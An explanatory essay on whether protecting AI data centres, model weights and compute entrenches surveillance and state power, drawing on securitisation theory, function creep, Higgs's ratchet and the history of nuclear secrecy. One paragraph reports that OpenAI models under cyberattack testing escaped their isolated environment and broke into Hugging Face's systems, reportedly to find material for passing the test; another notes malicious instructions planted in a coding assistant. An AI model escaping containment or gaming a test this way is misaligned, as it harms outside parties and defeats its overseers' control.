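# Does Securing AI Infrastructure Entrench Surveillance and Concentrate State Power?

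## What does securing AI infrastructure involve, and what is the worry about it?

AI infrastructure consists of the data centres that advanced artificial intelligence depends on, the computing clusters and chips inside them, and stored model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Companies protect it because it is expensive and competitors would like to copy it. Governments increasingly protect it for national security, because AI systems now support military planning, intelligence analysis and much ordinary commerce.

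Securing AI infrastructure involves measures ranging from fences and guards to background checks on engineers and rules about who may rent computing power. Police, intelligence, defence and homeland-security bodies, and the offices that direct them, take part in many of them. Critics worry that the work will lead to security expansion, meaning growth in these security institutions' surveillance or central control beyond what the original protective task needed. People disagree about whether protection causes this expansion and how much of it would have happened anyway.

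### What there is to protect

A data centre is a building that houses servers, with the storage, networking, power and cooling they need. In *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, Lee (2025) distinguishes two kinds built for AI: training centres, where developers process large amounts of data to produce a model, and inference centres, which run finished models for users. The chips in a training centre form a cluster, a very large number of processors working on one job at once. Engineers call the chips' computing power compute, and measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or chip-hours.

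Model weights need different protection than buildings and machines do. An operator notices at once when a building burns or a cluster stops, but may not notice when someone copies the weights, because the original stays in place. The thief has the model from then on. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of Financial Times reporting, explains that the thief avoids most of the cost of developing the model and can run it without the safety restrictions that the developer applies to the public version.

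### The threats

Of the threats to AI infrastructure, physical attack has the clearest public record. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. The strikes damaged structures, cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused more damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence operations. In September AWS said that it could not restore data held only at two of the facilities, according to Mint's *Decoded*. In October Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centres, which housed three of the Russian technology company's supercomputers. These attacks are good evidence that armed forces treat data centres as targets,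 but they all took place in open wars, so they are weak evidence of how much danger a site in Virginia faces.

There are more warnings about theft by states than public proof of it. In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". Distillation means sending a model very large numbers of queries and training a second model on the answers, which copies much of the first model's behaviour without taking its weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, a report that urges the president to list AI as critical infrastructure, treats distillation alongside the theft of weights, but the two need different defences. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just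 below the third of five security levels proposed by the research organisation RAND (2024). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify the report.

Insiders already have access that an outside thief would have to gain. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while secretly working with two companies in Beijing. A federal jury in California convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the Justice Department's first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). In August the judge acquitted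 Ding of espionage but upheld the theft conviction. The evidence did not prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

In a later insider case, which still rests on allegation, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that they argued for his detention by citing his resources and his "ties to Saudi Arabia". Whether such a person is a dishonest employee or a foreign agent matters because an employer and ordinary prosecutors can deal with a dishonest employee, while a suspected agent is a case for counterintelligence officers, who have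 wider surveillance powers. In Ding's case, the government's more serious charge did not survive the judge's review.

Sabotage can reach AI systems through software, suppliers or utilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation recount that in July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. In 2024 a ransomware attack hit Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centres. *Data Center Security* (2026), a briefing for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, cites warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are gaining access to critical-infrastructure networks so that they can disrupt those networks in a later crisis.

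The newest threat is an AI agent that acts outside its authorisation. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off their usual safeguards because it expected the models to stay inside an isolated test environment. The models found a vulnerability, reached the internet and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Conger's *Autonomous Threat*, OpenAI said the models were looking for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI then put strict controls on its infrastructure, accepting that this would slow its research. Such controls mainly restrict software, so countering this threat does not by itself require watching more people.

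OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities about the 2026 intrusion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. It did not do so in early 2023, when a hacker took details of its technology from an internal staff forum. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual and told neither the public nor the FBI, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The 2026 intrusion had an outside victim, which may explain the difference.

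### The measures, and whom they touch

Defenders combine several kinds of measure, and each puts different people under observation and strengthens different hands.

| Measure | What it involves | People under observation | Who gains authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and perimeters | Fences, cameras, vehicle barriers, patrol drones | Staff, visitors, passers-by, protesters | Operators, private guards, local police |
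| Staff vetting | Background checks, insider-threat programmes | Applicants, employees, contractors | Employers; government vetting bodies where a job needs clearance |
| Access controls | Few people with access to weights; logs of what they do | Researchers and engineers | Company security teams |
| Customer checks | Identity checks on those who rent compute; sometimes reports to government | Cloud customers | Cloud providers; the agencies that receive reports |
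| Chip tracking | Records or signals of where advanced chips are after sale | Buyers, resellers, data-centre operators | Export-control officials, chip makers |
| Threat intelligence | Companies and agencies exchange warnings | Suspected attackers, and anyone else a report names | Intelligence agencies, police |

Physical security measures differ a good deal in how much they let operators observe. A fence records nobody, while cameras record anyone who comes near. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports that some operators now fly drones to widen the area their guards can see. The security firm Pinkerton goes further and recommends "local community intelligence", a phrase that could cover anything from burglary figures to news of a planned protest. In *Changing hybrid threat to data centres*, the British consultants Barnett and Wilson include public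 scrutiny of water and electricity use in their account of who takes an interest in a site. They accept that most of the resulting activity will be lawful, but still advise operators to consider trespass and disruption. A security plan that covers the surrounding community also covers people who merely oppose the building, and police reports on data-centre opponents are the most serious form of this problem.

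Far fewer people are watched inside the company. RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of weights on a limited number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people authorised to access them, and run insider-threat programmes. The employer does the monitoring, and the law sets some limits on how it chooses staff. The Star-Advertiser notes that OpenAI cannot exclude people because of their nationality under federal and Californian law.

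Of the security measures, customer checks and chip tracking extend furthest beyond the data center. Brookings argues for tracking advanced chips after sale because some are portable enough to smuggle. But tracking is not enough if a buyer can rent access to the chips instead. Shenzhen University, for example, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through AWS, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Such cases have led to interest in know-your-customer rules, which require providers to verify who their customers are and, in some cases, to report them.

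Authority tends to move to whoever can do what the operator cannot. A company can hire guards, but aviation law generally forbids it to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission, as Stokel-Walker explains in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Scientific American article in Ukrainian translation. Defence against the kind of attack that hit the Gulf therefore has to involve the state. Governments also hold classified information on what foreign services can do, which is why the experts in the Financial Times report want AI companies to work more closely with Washington. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a Police1 article by a writer who has spent decades in policing and national security, argues for a larger local role, with police chiefs and sheriffs helping to write the emergency plans and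 the industry supporting their training.

### Surveillance and concentration

Increased surveillance and concentrated state power are separate outcomes, and each needs its own evidence. Surveillance increases when someone observes more people or activities than before. It can be measured by how many people are observed, which records are kept, how long the holder keeps them and who may search them. Power becomes more concentrated when fewer state bodies make more of the decisions, with fewer checks from courts, legislatures or independent auditors.

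A laboratory that logs everything its researchers do with the weights, and keeps the logs to itself, increases surveillance without giving the state any more power. Critical infrastructure designation, the official listing of a sector as vital, can have the opposite effect. Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the government would name a lead agency for AI, define which companies belong to the sector and develop security standards for it, all of which it could do without observing any more members of the public. The plan would concentrate power if it moved decisions from several bodies to one, and if Congress and the courts then had little say in how that body used them. The Police1 proposal to give many local forces a role would spread authority more widely, but might well increase the number of people under observation.

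Not every increase in surveillance is an expansion in the disputed sense. Checking identities at the gate of a data centre is plainly part of protecting it. Keeping a file on a resident who spoke against the building at a planning meeting is very hard to defend as protection. A camera that records every car on the public road outside falls somewhere between, and reasonable people will judge it differently depending on how serious they think the threat is and what happens to the recordings.

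### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Much of the argument does not distinguish between three claims of very different strength: that expansion is possible, that protection makes it more likely, and that the expansion lasts after the threat has passed.

Showing that a wider use is possible requires only a statute whose wording permits it, a technical system capable of it, or a single documented instance. Almost any security measure meets this standard, so meeting it proves little.

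Testing whether protecting AI infrastructure makes surveillance more likely to expand requires comparing what the state did with what it would have done anyway. Police forces were buying cameras and intelligence agencies were seeking data long before AI data centres mattered to either. Suppose, with invented figures, that a county with a new data centre goes from 20 number-plate readers to 60 over three years, while similar counties without one go from 20 to 50. The first county added 40 readers and the others added 30, so the data centre can explain only 10. It would be wrong to blame the data centre for all 40, or to dismiss the whole increase as modernisation that would have happened anyway.

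Real comparisons are less exact because developers choose sites for their electricity, land and politics, so counties with data centres already differ from their neighbours. National measures are even harder to study because they may leave no comparable place unaffected. The United Kingdom, for example, gave its data infrastructure as a whole critical status in September 2024. Researchers then have to rely on timing, differences between countries, and budget requests or internal papers in which officials explain why they want a purchase or a legal power. They also have to account for attacks that the protection prevented, since a government might have adopted harsher measures after a serious theft or strike.

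Testing whether security powers outlast a danger requires knowing when the danger ended and whether the agency still has the records, staff, money and legal authority afterward. A ceasefire can provide an end date for drone attacks, but espionage has no equivalent. If an agency keeps its powers while foreign services are still trying to steal model weights, that does not show that the powers have outlasted their purpose. In the meantime, researchers can check whether a measure shrinks when officials lower their own estimate of the threat, and whether scheduled reviews ever end anything. Many AI-specific measures are only a few years old, too recent to provide much evidence of this kind, so the evidence has to come mostly from the longer histories of other secured technologies.

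## How could protection turn into surveillance and central control?

Critics have proposed several ways in which guarding a building or logging who opened a file could lead to surveillance and central control. These explanations could all be true, but they predict different things, and people often cite evidence for one as though it supported them all.

### Securitisation

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde treated security as a speech act, a statement that, like a promise, is meant to change what people may do next. A speaker with some authority, usually an official, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and that normal politics is too slow to save it. The declaration succeeds only if an audience accepts it. The government can then take exceptional measures, such as secrecy, conscription or limits on rights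 that people would otherwise defend.

A declaration that has not yet persuaded its audience is only a "securitising move". *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) gives a likely example, in which security hawks such as Senator Josh Hawley describe dependence on other countries for AI inputs as an existential risk. Frazier expects such language to justify concentrated control, with regulators steering AI development through approved channels and institutions with security clearances. He also describes a vicious circle in which each country's defensive measures reduce cooperation and so help create the hostile world the country feared.

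But Frazier also attributes centralisation to the high cost of chip factories and large clusters, which favours state-backed bodies and firms with ties to defence. Cost would have this effect even if nobody mentioned a threat, so central control over AI is not enough to show that securitisation took place. A researcher would need to find a claim of an existential threat, followed by its acceptance and then a measure that broke the ordinary rules. The theory does not apply if a government protects data centres through normal budgets, published standards and contested legislation, however large the programme becomes.

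The theory has two limits for this question. It doesn't say clearly who the audience is, and if three ministers in a closed room can count, almost any decision will count as accepted. Buzan and his co-authors also deliberately set aside whether the threat is real. The drones that hit the Gulf data centres were real, and an exceptional response to them might be justified.

### Function creep

Function creep usually means using a system or its data for unapproved purposes. Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of technology law, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it. In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), he defined it more narrowly as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is transformative but hard to perceive, and therefore open to dispute. In his view, the problem is that a system becomes a different kind of thing without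 anyone having had a chance to object.

In a hypothetical case, a data centre operator installs cameras that read number plates on the approach road, to spot vehicles that might carry a bomb. The system stores every plate because storage is cheap. A detective then asks for a week of records to find a stolen car. The request is reasonable, and it costs almost nothing because the operator has already paid for the cameras. After enough such requests, officers treat the system as a general record of local movements, and one of them uses it to see who came to a protest. Koops's definition would not apply if the county council had instead voted in public to let police search the records for stolen cars, even if residents disliked the decision.

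The best evidence would be the system's own search logs. If a growing share of searches is unrelated to the site, and nobody approved the change, function creep has occurred. If that share stays flat for years even though officers could easily have searched more widely, the function creep explanation fails for that system.

*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, argues that AI tools built for the military move quickly into domestic use. It cites Israel's Facial Recognition Bill of 2024 and a US Government Accountability Office report on federal agencies that used facial recognition services from military vendors without proper authorisation. These cases are related to function creep but are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Function creep is the use of an existing system beyond its original limits, whereas a police force that buys a product first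 made for an army has acquired a new system.

### Agency incentives

An agency that misses an attack faces inquiries, resignations and perhaps dismantling. If it watches a thousand innocent people, most of them never find out. Even careful, well-meaning officials who want to avoid blame will therefore watch more people than they would if they were also held responsible for the harm to those they watch.

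A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let *p* be the chance that a person is planning an attack, *M* the agency's loss from missing an attacker, and *W* its loss from watching an innocent person. If surveillance would stop the attack, the agency gains by watching whenever *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *M*). Suppose *M* is 10,000 and *W* is 1, both invented figures. The agency should then watch anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attacker. If the harm to an innocent person is 100, and the agency had to count it, the threshold would be about 1 in 100. The agency watches people between the two thresholds only because it doesn't have to count the harm to those who are innocent.

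The head of security at an AI company makes a similar calculation about employees with access to the model weights. The incentive can therefore increase surveillance without giving the state any power.

There is an innocent explanation for much of the same behaviour. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004) points out that an attack gives officials new information. The attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that airline security had wrongly assumed that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly the aircraft. Stricter screening afterwards could be a sensible correction. To separate the two explanations, researchers can look for times when blame and danger did not rise or fall together. If surveillance grows after a scandal over a missed warning, without new information about the threat, the incentive to avoid blame is probably contributing. If agencies regularly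 close programmes that yield few leads, that incentive is weaker than the model suggests. Budgets also limit surveillance, since analysts who watch too many people may overlook a real threat.

### Secrecy

Agencies have good reason to keep the details of defences secret, because attackers could use them. But the same secrecy often covers how many people an agency watches, what it finds and how often it makes mistakes. Judges, legislators and reporters then cannot tell whether a security measure is needed or whether someone is abusing it. The agency can also publish an alarming warning while withholding the evidence that would put it in proportion.

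Barez and colleagues give several examples from democracies. They report that oversight bodies could not inspect the raw datasets gathered under British and French interception laws, and that legislators learned only after leaks about secret risk-scoring systems, including a Dutch model for finding welfare fraud. In 2024 the German outlet Netzpolitik published a leaked paper in which a group of senior EU officials made 42 recommendations, including retaining telecommunications data and giving the state access to encrypted software. The European Commission later released the document, but under its rules the public would not have seen such a paper without the leak.

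One of their examples is PRISM, a US programme that collected data from internet companies. They wrongly say it began without the knowledge of Congress. Congress had passed the law behind it, and the intelligence committees received classified briefings. But most members and nearly all the public did not know how officials were using that law until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Their argument still works because secrecy had reduced the number of people who could object.

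These examples cannot show how often secrecy hides abuse. People leak documents about programmes that disturb them, so the public record contains far more failures than proper conduct. Better evidence would come from overseers with full clearance. Secrecy from the public does less harm than critics suppose if these overseers regularly find and stop misuse on their own, but the critics are right if misuse is almost always corrected only after a leak or a lawsuit.

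### Chokepoints

Valuable things are easier to guard when they are in few places. RAND's advice to keep model weights on a limited number of monitored systems follows this logic. But a government that wants to seize, copy or switch off a model has fewer operators to deal with when the weights are in three places rather than thirty.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why compute is especially open to control. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that someone can physically deny them to a user, which is far harder with data or algorithms. Officials can measure compute, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips. These properties let inspectors find and protect a cluster, but they also let a government find it and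 shut it down. The paper is mainly about using them to govern AI well, though it lists threats to privacy and the centralisation of power among the risks.

One party can control a chokepoint, or several can share control of it. Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control as one option, under which a risky training run could go ahead only if several parties agreed. One data center run this way could therefore be subject to more checks than ten data centers controlled by a single ministry.

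Concentration improves security against only some threats. It helps prevent theft, since each extra copy of the weights is another copy to steal. But dispersal protects better against drones and missiles. After the Gulf strikes, customers with copies of their data elsewhere were safer. The chokepoint argument is therefore stronger where governments fear spies than where they fear bombardment.

Assets may be concentrated for reasons other than security. Chip production, for example, came to depend on a few companies because the machinery is so expensive and difficult to build. To show that protection led to central control, a researcher would have to find cases in which a security rule closed sites or drove out small operators that could otherwise have stayed in business, and the state then used its easier access to give orders.

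### Shared interests of firms and agencies

A company that runs a data centre wants threat warnings, a quick police response and, if possible, rules that its rivals find hard to meet. Agencies want records that they could not easily collect themselves. Each can supply what the other wants, and once they start doing so, the people best placed to reveal the harms also benefit from the arrangement.

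Barez and colleagues show how large such arrangements can become. Amazon's Ring, which sells doorbell cameras, had more than 1,300 partnerships with US police forces before it paused its portal for police requests in 2024. The European public-sector contracts of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, grew from tens of millions of euros in 2016 to hundreds of millions in 2024. Barez and colleagues also note that trade-secret law can keep the technical details of such work from oversight committees, so commercial secrecy can add to official secrecy.

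None of this evidence concerns the protection of AI infrastructure, and the examples were chosen to support a call for technical safeguards. The closest evidence about AI companies is their lobbying. Frazier notes that in 2025 OpenAI urged Washington to expand domestic chip production, and that Anthropic asked for tighter export controls covering more types of chip. Both requests would have brought government further into the industry and suited the companies that made them, but neither involved giving agencies customer data.

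Firms also have reasons to resist. Customers may leave a cloud provider that reports on them, and Sastry and colleagues warn that compute rules could expose sensitive commercial information. The explanation is more plausible if companies quietly hand over more than the law requires, and less plausible if they fight disclosure in court or publish each request they receive.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of why state power might outlast a danger. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the American government grew in steps during the twentieth century, above all in the two world wars and the Great Depression, and shrank only part of the way back after each.

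Higgs cared more about how far a government's authority over economic decisions reached than about how much it spent. A government that hires more soldiers at market wages grows but does nothing new. When it drafts them, or takes raw materials instead of buying them, it extends its authority. In his view, war requires the state to do more of its traditional work but does not strictly require it to extend its authority.

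He divided each episode into five stages: normal times, rapid expansion, a plateau, retrenchment and a new normality. His ratchet allows for some shrinking after a crisis, and for growth that crises don't cause. He assumed that government was growing anyway, and compared its size after the crisis with the size it would have reached on the earlier trend. Suppose an index of state authority stands at 100 and would reach 110 in ten years without a crisis. A crisis pushes it to 180, and by the end of the decade it has fallen to 130. The ratchet accounts for 20 of the 30 points of growth, because the earlier trend would have produced the other 10. If later growth slowed until the index was back on that trend, the crisis would have had no permanent effect.

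Higgs argued that the expansion begins with the public. In an emergency, people want the government to act and have less patience for debate, which gives officials more freedom to follow their own preferences. But support falls as costs rise, and taxes are the easiest cost to see. Governments therefore prefer to order people to give up resources, because that cost appears in no budget. A similar choice arises in securing AI infrastructure. An agency could pay for its own investigators, or it could require cloud providers to check their customers and keep records on them. The second option looks cheaper to taxpayers, but providers and customers bear the expense, and customers also lose some privacy.

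Higgs accepted that the retreat stops early partly because agencies and their clients defend their gains, but he thought this could not account for lasting changes in constitutional law or in what the public would tolerate. His main explanation was ideological learning. During a crisis, officials get better at running controls, while nobody learns how to manage without them. Citizens see that elections still take place and churches stay open, and conclude that the old warnings were exaggerated. Some people build careers inside the new system. When the next crisis comes, the public accepts controls more readily, and the agencies and legal precedents are already in place.

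### The reply of Posner and Vermeule

Later writers applied the idea of a ratchet to civil liberties, sometimes with less care. Crooked Timber (2010), an academic blog, discussed proposals to stop reading terrorism suspects their rights. It described a ratchet as a stable position that is easy to move in only one direction, said it was "clear enough" that one was operating in the erosion of the US constitution, and asked where the process would end.

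The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule had already disputed the ratchet, the idea that government powers rise in emergencies and don't fall back afterward. *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) defends judges who defer to the executive in wartime, and the ratchet was one of the two main arguments against that deference. Posner and Vermeule wrote that the argument lacks a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling. If voters and legislators can foresee that a power will outlast its purpose, it is hard to see why they would keep consenting to it. They also argued that the long growth of executive power has more to do with technology and population than with a series of emergencies, and that believers in the ratchet ignore the growth of individual rights over the same period.

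Posner and Vermeule returned to the subject in a chapter of *Terror in the Balance* (2007), in which they also disputed the claim that panic drives emergency policy. Even a critical review from the Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on executive power, called their arguments on these points cogent, though it said many readers would finish the book uneasy.

The United States has given up some of its emergency powers, so counting only those that remain makes such powers look more permanent than they are. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918 within three years, and the country ended nearly all rationing and price controls soon after the Second World War. In 2015 Congress stopped the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records.

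However, these withdrawals refute a stronger claim than the one Higgs made. He expected much of the expansion to disappear, and his argument concerns what is left. He also offered a mechanism, so the charge that there is none applies better to the writers who borrowed his metaphor. His mechanism, a change in ideology, is hard to test. Higgs conceded that ideology is difficult to observe directly and that in tests it tends to appear as whatever other causes fail to explain, though he thought shifts in the rhetoric of opinion leaders could reveal a change in it. He allowed that a crisis could also provoke a backlash in favour of smaller government, and left historians to determine which effect was larger.

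The dispute over whether emergencies drive long-term trends is also unsettled. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, written for the Independent Institute, Higgs recalled that fellow economists often dismissed emergencies as outliers around a trend with deeper causes, such as changes in population or voting rights. American history alone cannot show who is right, because it has only a few great crises per century and each is different. Statistical studies of states of emergency in many countries offer a larger sample.

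In a 2004 reply to the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule conceded that emergencies widen what is politically possible. They credited the Civil War with emancipation and the Depression with social security, labour regulation and the administrative state. Higgs tells much the same history but reaches the opposite moral judgement. The concession also fits poorly with Posner and Vermeule's earlier claim that technology and demography explain the growth of executive power. They can fairly answer that people kept social security because they liked it, and that no ratchet is needed to explain why a popular law survives.

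American law has one mechanism of the kind they asked for, the sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress can give the president a power by simple majority with the president's signature, but without a sunset clause it needs two-thirds of both chambers to take that power back from a president who objects.

Three parts of Higgs's argument therefore hold up well. First, crises tend to widen executive authority. Vermeule (2008) accepts this and asks only whether executives receive more than rational legislators would give them. Second, agencies, staff and precedents from a crisis can survive it. Third, governments have a reason to prefer measures whose costs stay off the budget. The idea that every crisis leaves the state permanently stronger does not hold up, and Higgs's theory of ideological learning remains plausible but unproven. He was also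 writing about control of the economy, so applying his argument to surveillance needs its own evidence.

### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | More surveillance? | More central control? | Persistence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitisation | Only if the exceptional measure involves watching people | Yes, as the executive escapes ordinary checks | Only if permanent institutions take over the emergency role |
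| Function creep | Yes, through new uses of existing records | Not by itself | Yes, once users rely on the system |
| Agency incentives | Yes, and most directly | Weakly, since many agencies may each expand | Yes, because officials fear blame for ending a measure too soon |
| Secrecy | Indirectly, by hiding excess | Yes, by weakening courts and legislatures | Yes, by delaying correction |
| Chokepoints | Mainly of operators and customers | Yes, and most directly | While the assets stay concentrated |
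| Shared interests | Yes, through exchanges of data | Only if firms come to depend on one agency | While both sides gain |
| Ratchet | Only if crisis powers include surveillance | Yes, through wider authority | Yes; this is its central claim |

Only securitisation and the ratchet need an emergency to start. The other mechanisms can work without one, through purchases, contracts and routine requests for records, so a search limited to emergency laws would miss many of their predicted effects.

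## What happened when nuclear, chemical and financial systems were secured?

Nuclear power offers the longest test of these mechanisms, since fifty years have passed since critics predicted that democracies would lose their freedoms by protecting plutonium. Three other sectors also offer comparisons. The security system for chemical plants lapsed, the one for pathogen laboratories stayed small, and the one for banks kept growing.

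### Atomic secrecy and vetting

The US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after Hiroshima. The act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a near-monopoly over fissionable material and the plants that made it. It also created a category called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out, so lawyers call it "born secret". The FBI had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of anyone who would see it. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

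The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 centralised a great deal of power, though less than a rival bill that would have given military officers a larger role. Congress also set up a joint committee to watch the Atomic Energy Commission closely.

The vetting soon affected people who weren't spies. In 1954 the AEC revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, after a hearing that examined his old communist connections and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The FBI had listened to his telephone calls, including some with his lawyers. In 2022, 55 years after he died, the Department of Energy vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

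Economic control loosened much faster. A new Act in 1954 let private companies own reactors, and ten years later Congress let them own the fuel. Secrecy lasted longer. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar material. *Born Secret*, a book on the case, reproduces Morland's article. Restricted data is still a legal category. Of the powers created in 1946, secrecy and vetting have lasted best, though this doesn't prove that the secrecy outlived its purpose, since knowledge of weapon design is still dangerous.

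### The plutonium warnings

Nuclear reactors produce plutonium. It stays inside the spent fuel, which is radioactive enough to deter thieves, unless a reprocessing plant separates it. In the early 1970s the nuclear industry wanted to separate plutonium routinely and use it as new fuel. Separated plutonium is far easier to steal, because one person can carry it in a light, airtight container.

In *Policing Plutonium*, an article in a Harvard law journal, Ayres (1975) worked out what guarding plutonium would require. He accepted that two decades of security in the private nuclear industry had posed no serious threat to civil liberties, but his prediction was about what would happen if plutonium went into commercial circulation.

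Ayres started from the way plants accounted for plutonium. They measured what came in and what went out, but no measurement is exact, and the AEC tolerated an error of 0.5 per cent. If a plant handled 2,000 kilograms between two inventories, ten kilograms could go missing within the permitted error, and international inspectors treat eight as enough for a bomb. An employee could therefore steal enough for a bomb in small amounts without the accounts showing it. Ayres concluded that plants would have to vet and monitor their workers. Congress had already amended the law in 1974 to allow investigations of workers' "character, associations, and loyalty", the same test that the 1946 Act had applied to people with access to secrets.

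Outsiders might also attack, and the Rosenbaum Report, written for the AEC, advised planning for fifteen trained attackers, up to three of them insiders. It called intelligence one of the most important defences, especially the infiltration of suspect groups, and recommended that the AEC press the FBI and CIA to do more of it. Ayres thought the courts would offer little resistance. Judges had refused none of the 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971, and five of 860 in 1972.

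Ayres expected the harshest measures to follow a theft of plutonium. Instruments of the time could not detect well-wrapped plutonium from a distance, so police would have to enter buildings and search cars one by one. The Supreme Court had already allowed housing inspectors to obtain warrants covering a whole area, and Ayres thought judges would extend that reasoning to a citywide search for a bomb. If the thieves issued a threat, martial law might follow. He wanted Congress to weigh these consequences before it allowed plutonium recycling, because afterwards each measure would seem overwhelmingly justified.

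Ayres also cited a working plant in Oklahoma, where Kerr-McGee processed nuclear fuel. The company made employees take lie-detector tests with questions about union membership, contact with reporters, anti-nuclear activity and affairs with colleagues. It demoted those who refused. These questions had little to do with finding a thief, though a private employer was asking them, not the state.

In Britain, a royal commission chaired by the nuclear physicist Sir Brian Flowers reached similar conclusions. Flowers (1976), excerpted in *Concerns About the "Plutonium Economy"*, wrote that an effective security organisation could not wait for something to happen. It would have to infiltrate dangerous groups, monitor nuclear workers and members of the public, and have powers to search and to clear whole areas. The commission advised against relying on plutonium for something as basic as energy unless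 there was no reasonable alternative, and asked for a public debate first, though it did not oppose nuclear power as such. It was worried about what might happen "within the next fifty years", a period that ended in 2026.

Flowers complained that no official document the commission had seen showed any unease about the effects on a free society. When asked about this in the UK Parliament, energy secretary Tony Benn replied that the government had long recognised the dangers of plutonium and took strict measures to protect it. His reply addressed theft, but not the commission's question about how those measures would affect everyone else.

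The journalist Robert Jungk made a broader claim in *Der Atomstaat* (1977), known in English as *The Nuclear State*. He argued that nuclear technology left no room for error, sabotage or opposition, so a country that adopted it would have to supervise its workers and critics permanently and leave more and more decisions to experts and the police. Reprocessing was a prime example for Jungk, but he thought the same was true of nuclear power in general. Many democracies built reactors, so his claim is easier to test than Ayres's.

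### The bugging of Klaus Traube

Jungk could cite the recent case of Klaus Traube, who ran Interatom, the company developing West Germany's fast breeder, a reactor designed to run on plutonium and make more of it. Around New Year 1976, agents of the domestic intelligence service broke into Traube's house and hid a microphone. He had socialised with people on the radical left, and one former house guest, Hans-Joachim Klein, had just taken part in the attack on the OPEC oil ministers in Vienna. The fear, as Time magazine later summed it up, was that a brilliant scientist who knew how to build an atom bomb was mixing with terrorists.

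The microphone produced no evidence against Traube, but the service had shared its suspicions with his employer, and he lost his job. The public learned about the operation only in February 1977, when *Der Spiegel* published leaked documents. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, first defended the bugging, then declared Traube innocent. He resigned the following year, partly because of the affair. Traube became one of the country's best-known opponents of nuclear power.

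This was very close to what Flowers had described, and it had already happened when the royal commission published its report. But nuclear security was only part of the explanation. West Germany was campaigning against left-wing terrorism at the time, and Bahn, in a thesis on that campaign, groups the Traube case with other bugging scandals of the period, including one in a prison. A car company executive with the same friends might also have attracted attention. The service was looking at Traube's friends because of the terrorism scare, and was probably willing to break into his home because he had access to plutonium.

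The scandal ended a minister's career and made such operations politically dangerous for a time. But in 1998, mainly because of organised crime, Germany amended its constitution to let police bug homes in serious criminal cases. The Constitutional Court restricted the practice in 2004.

### Did the prediction fail?

The plutonium economy never developed in the United States. India tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor, and President Ford responded in 1976 by putting commercial reprocessing on hold. President Carter deferred it indefinitely the next year. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but by then uranium was cheap and companies saw no profit in recycling. Concern about civil liberties played at most a small part in these decisions, so critics can't credit their warnings for the outcome. American freedoms don't prove the warnings wrong either, because Ayres predicted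 harm to civil liberties only if a plutonium economy developed.

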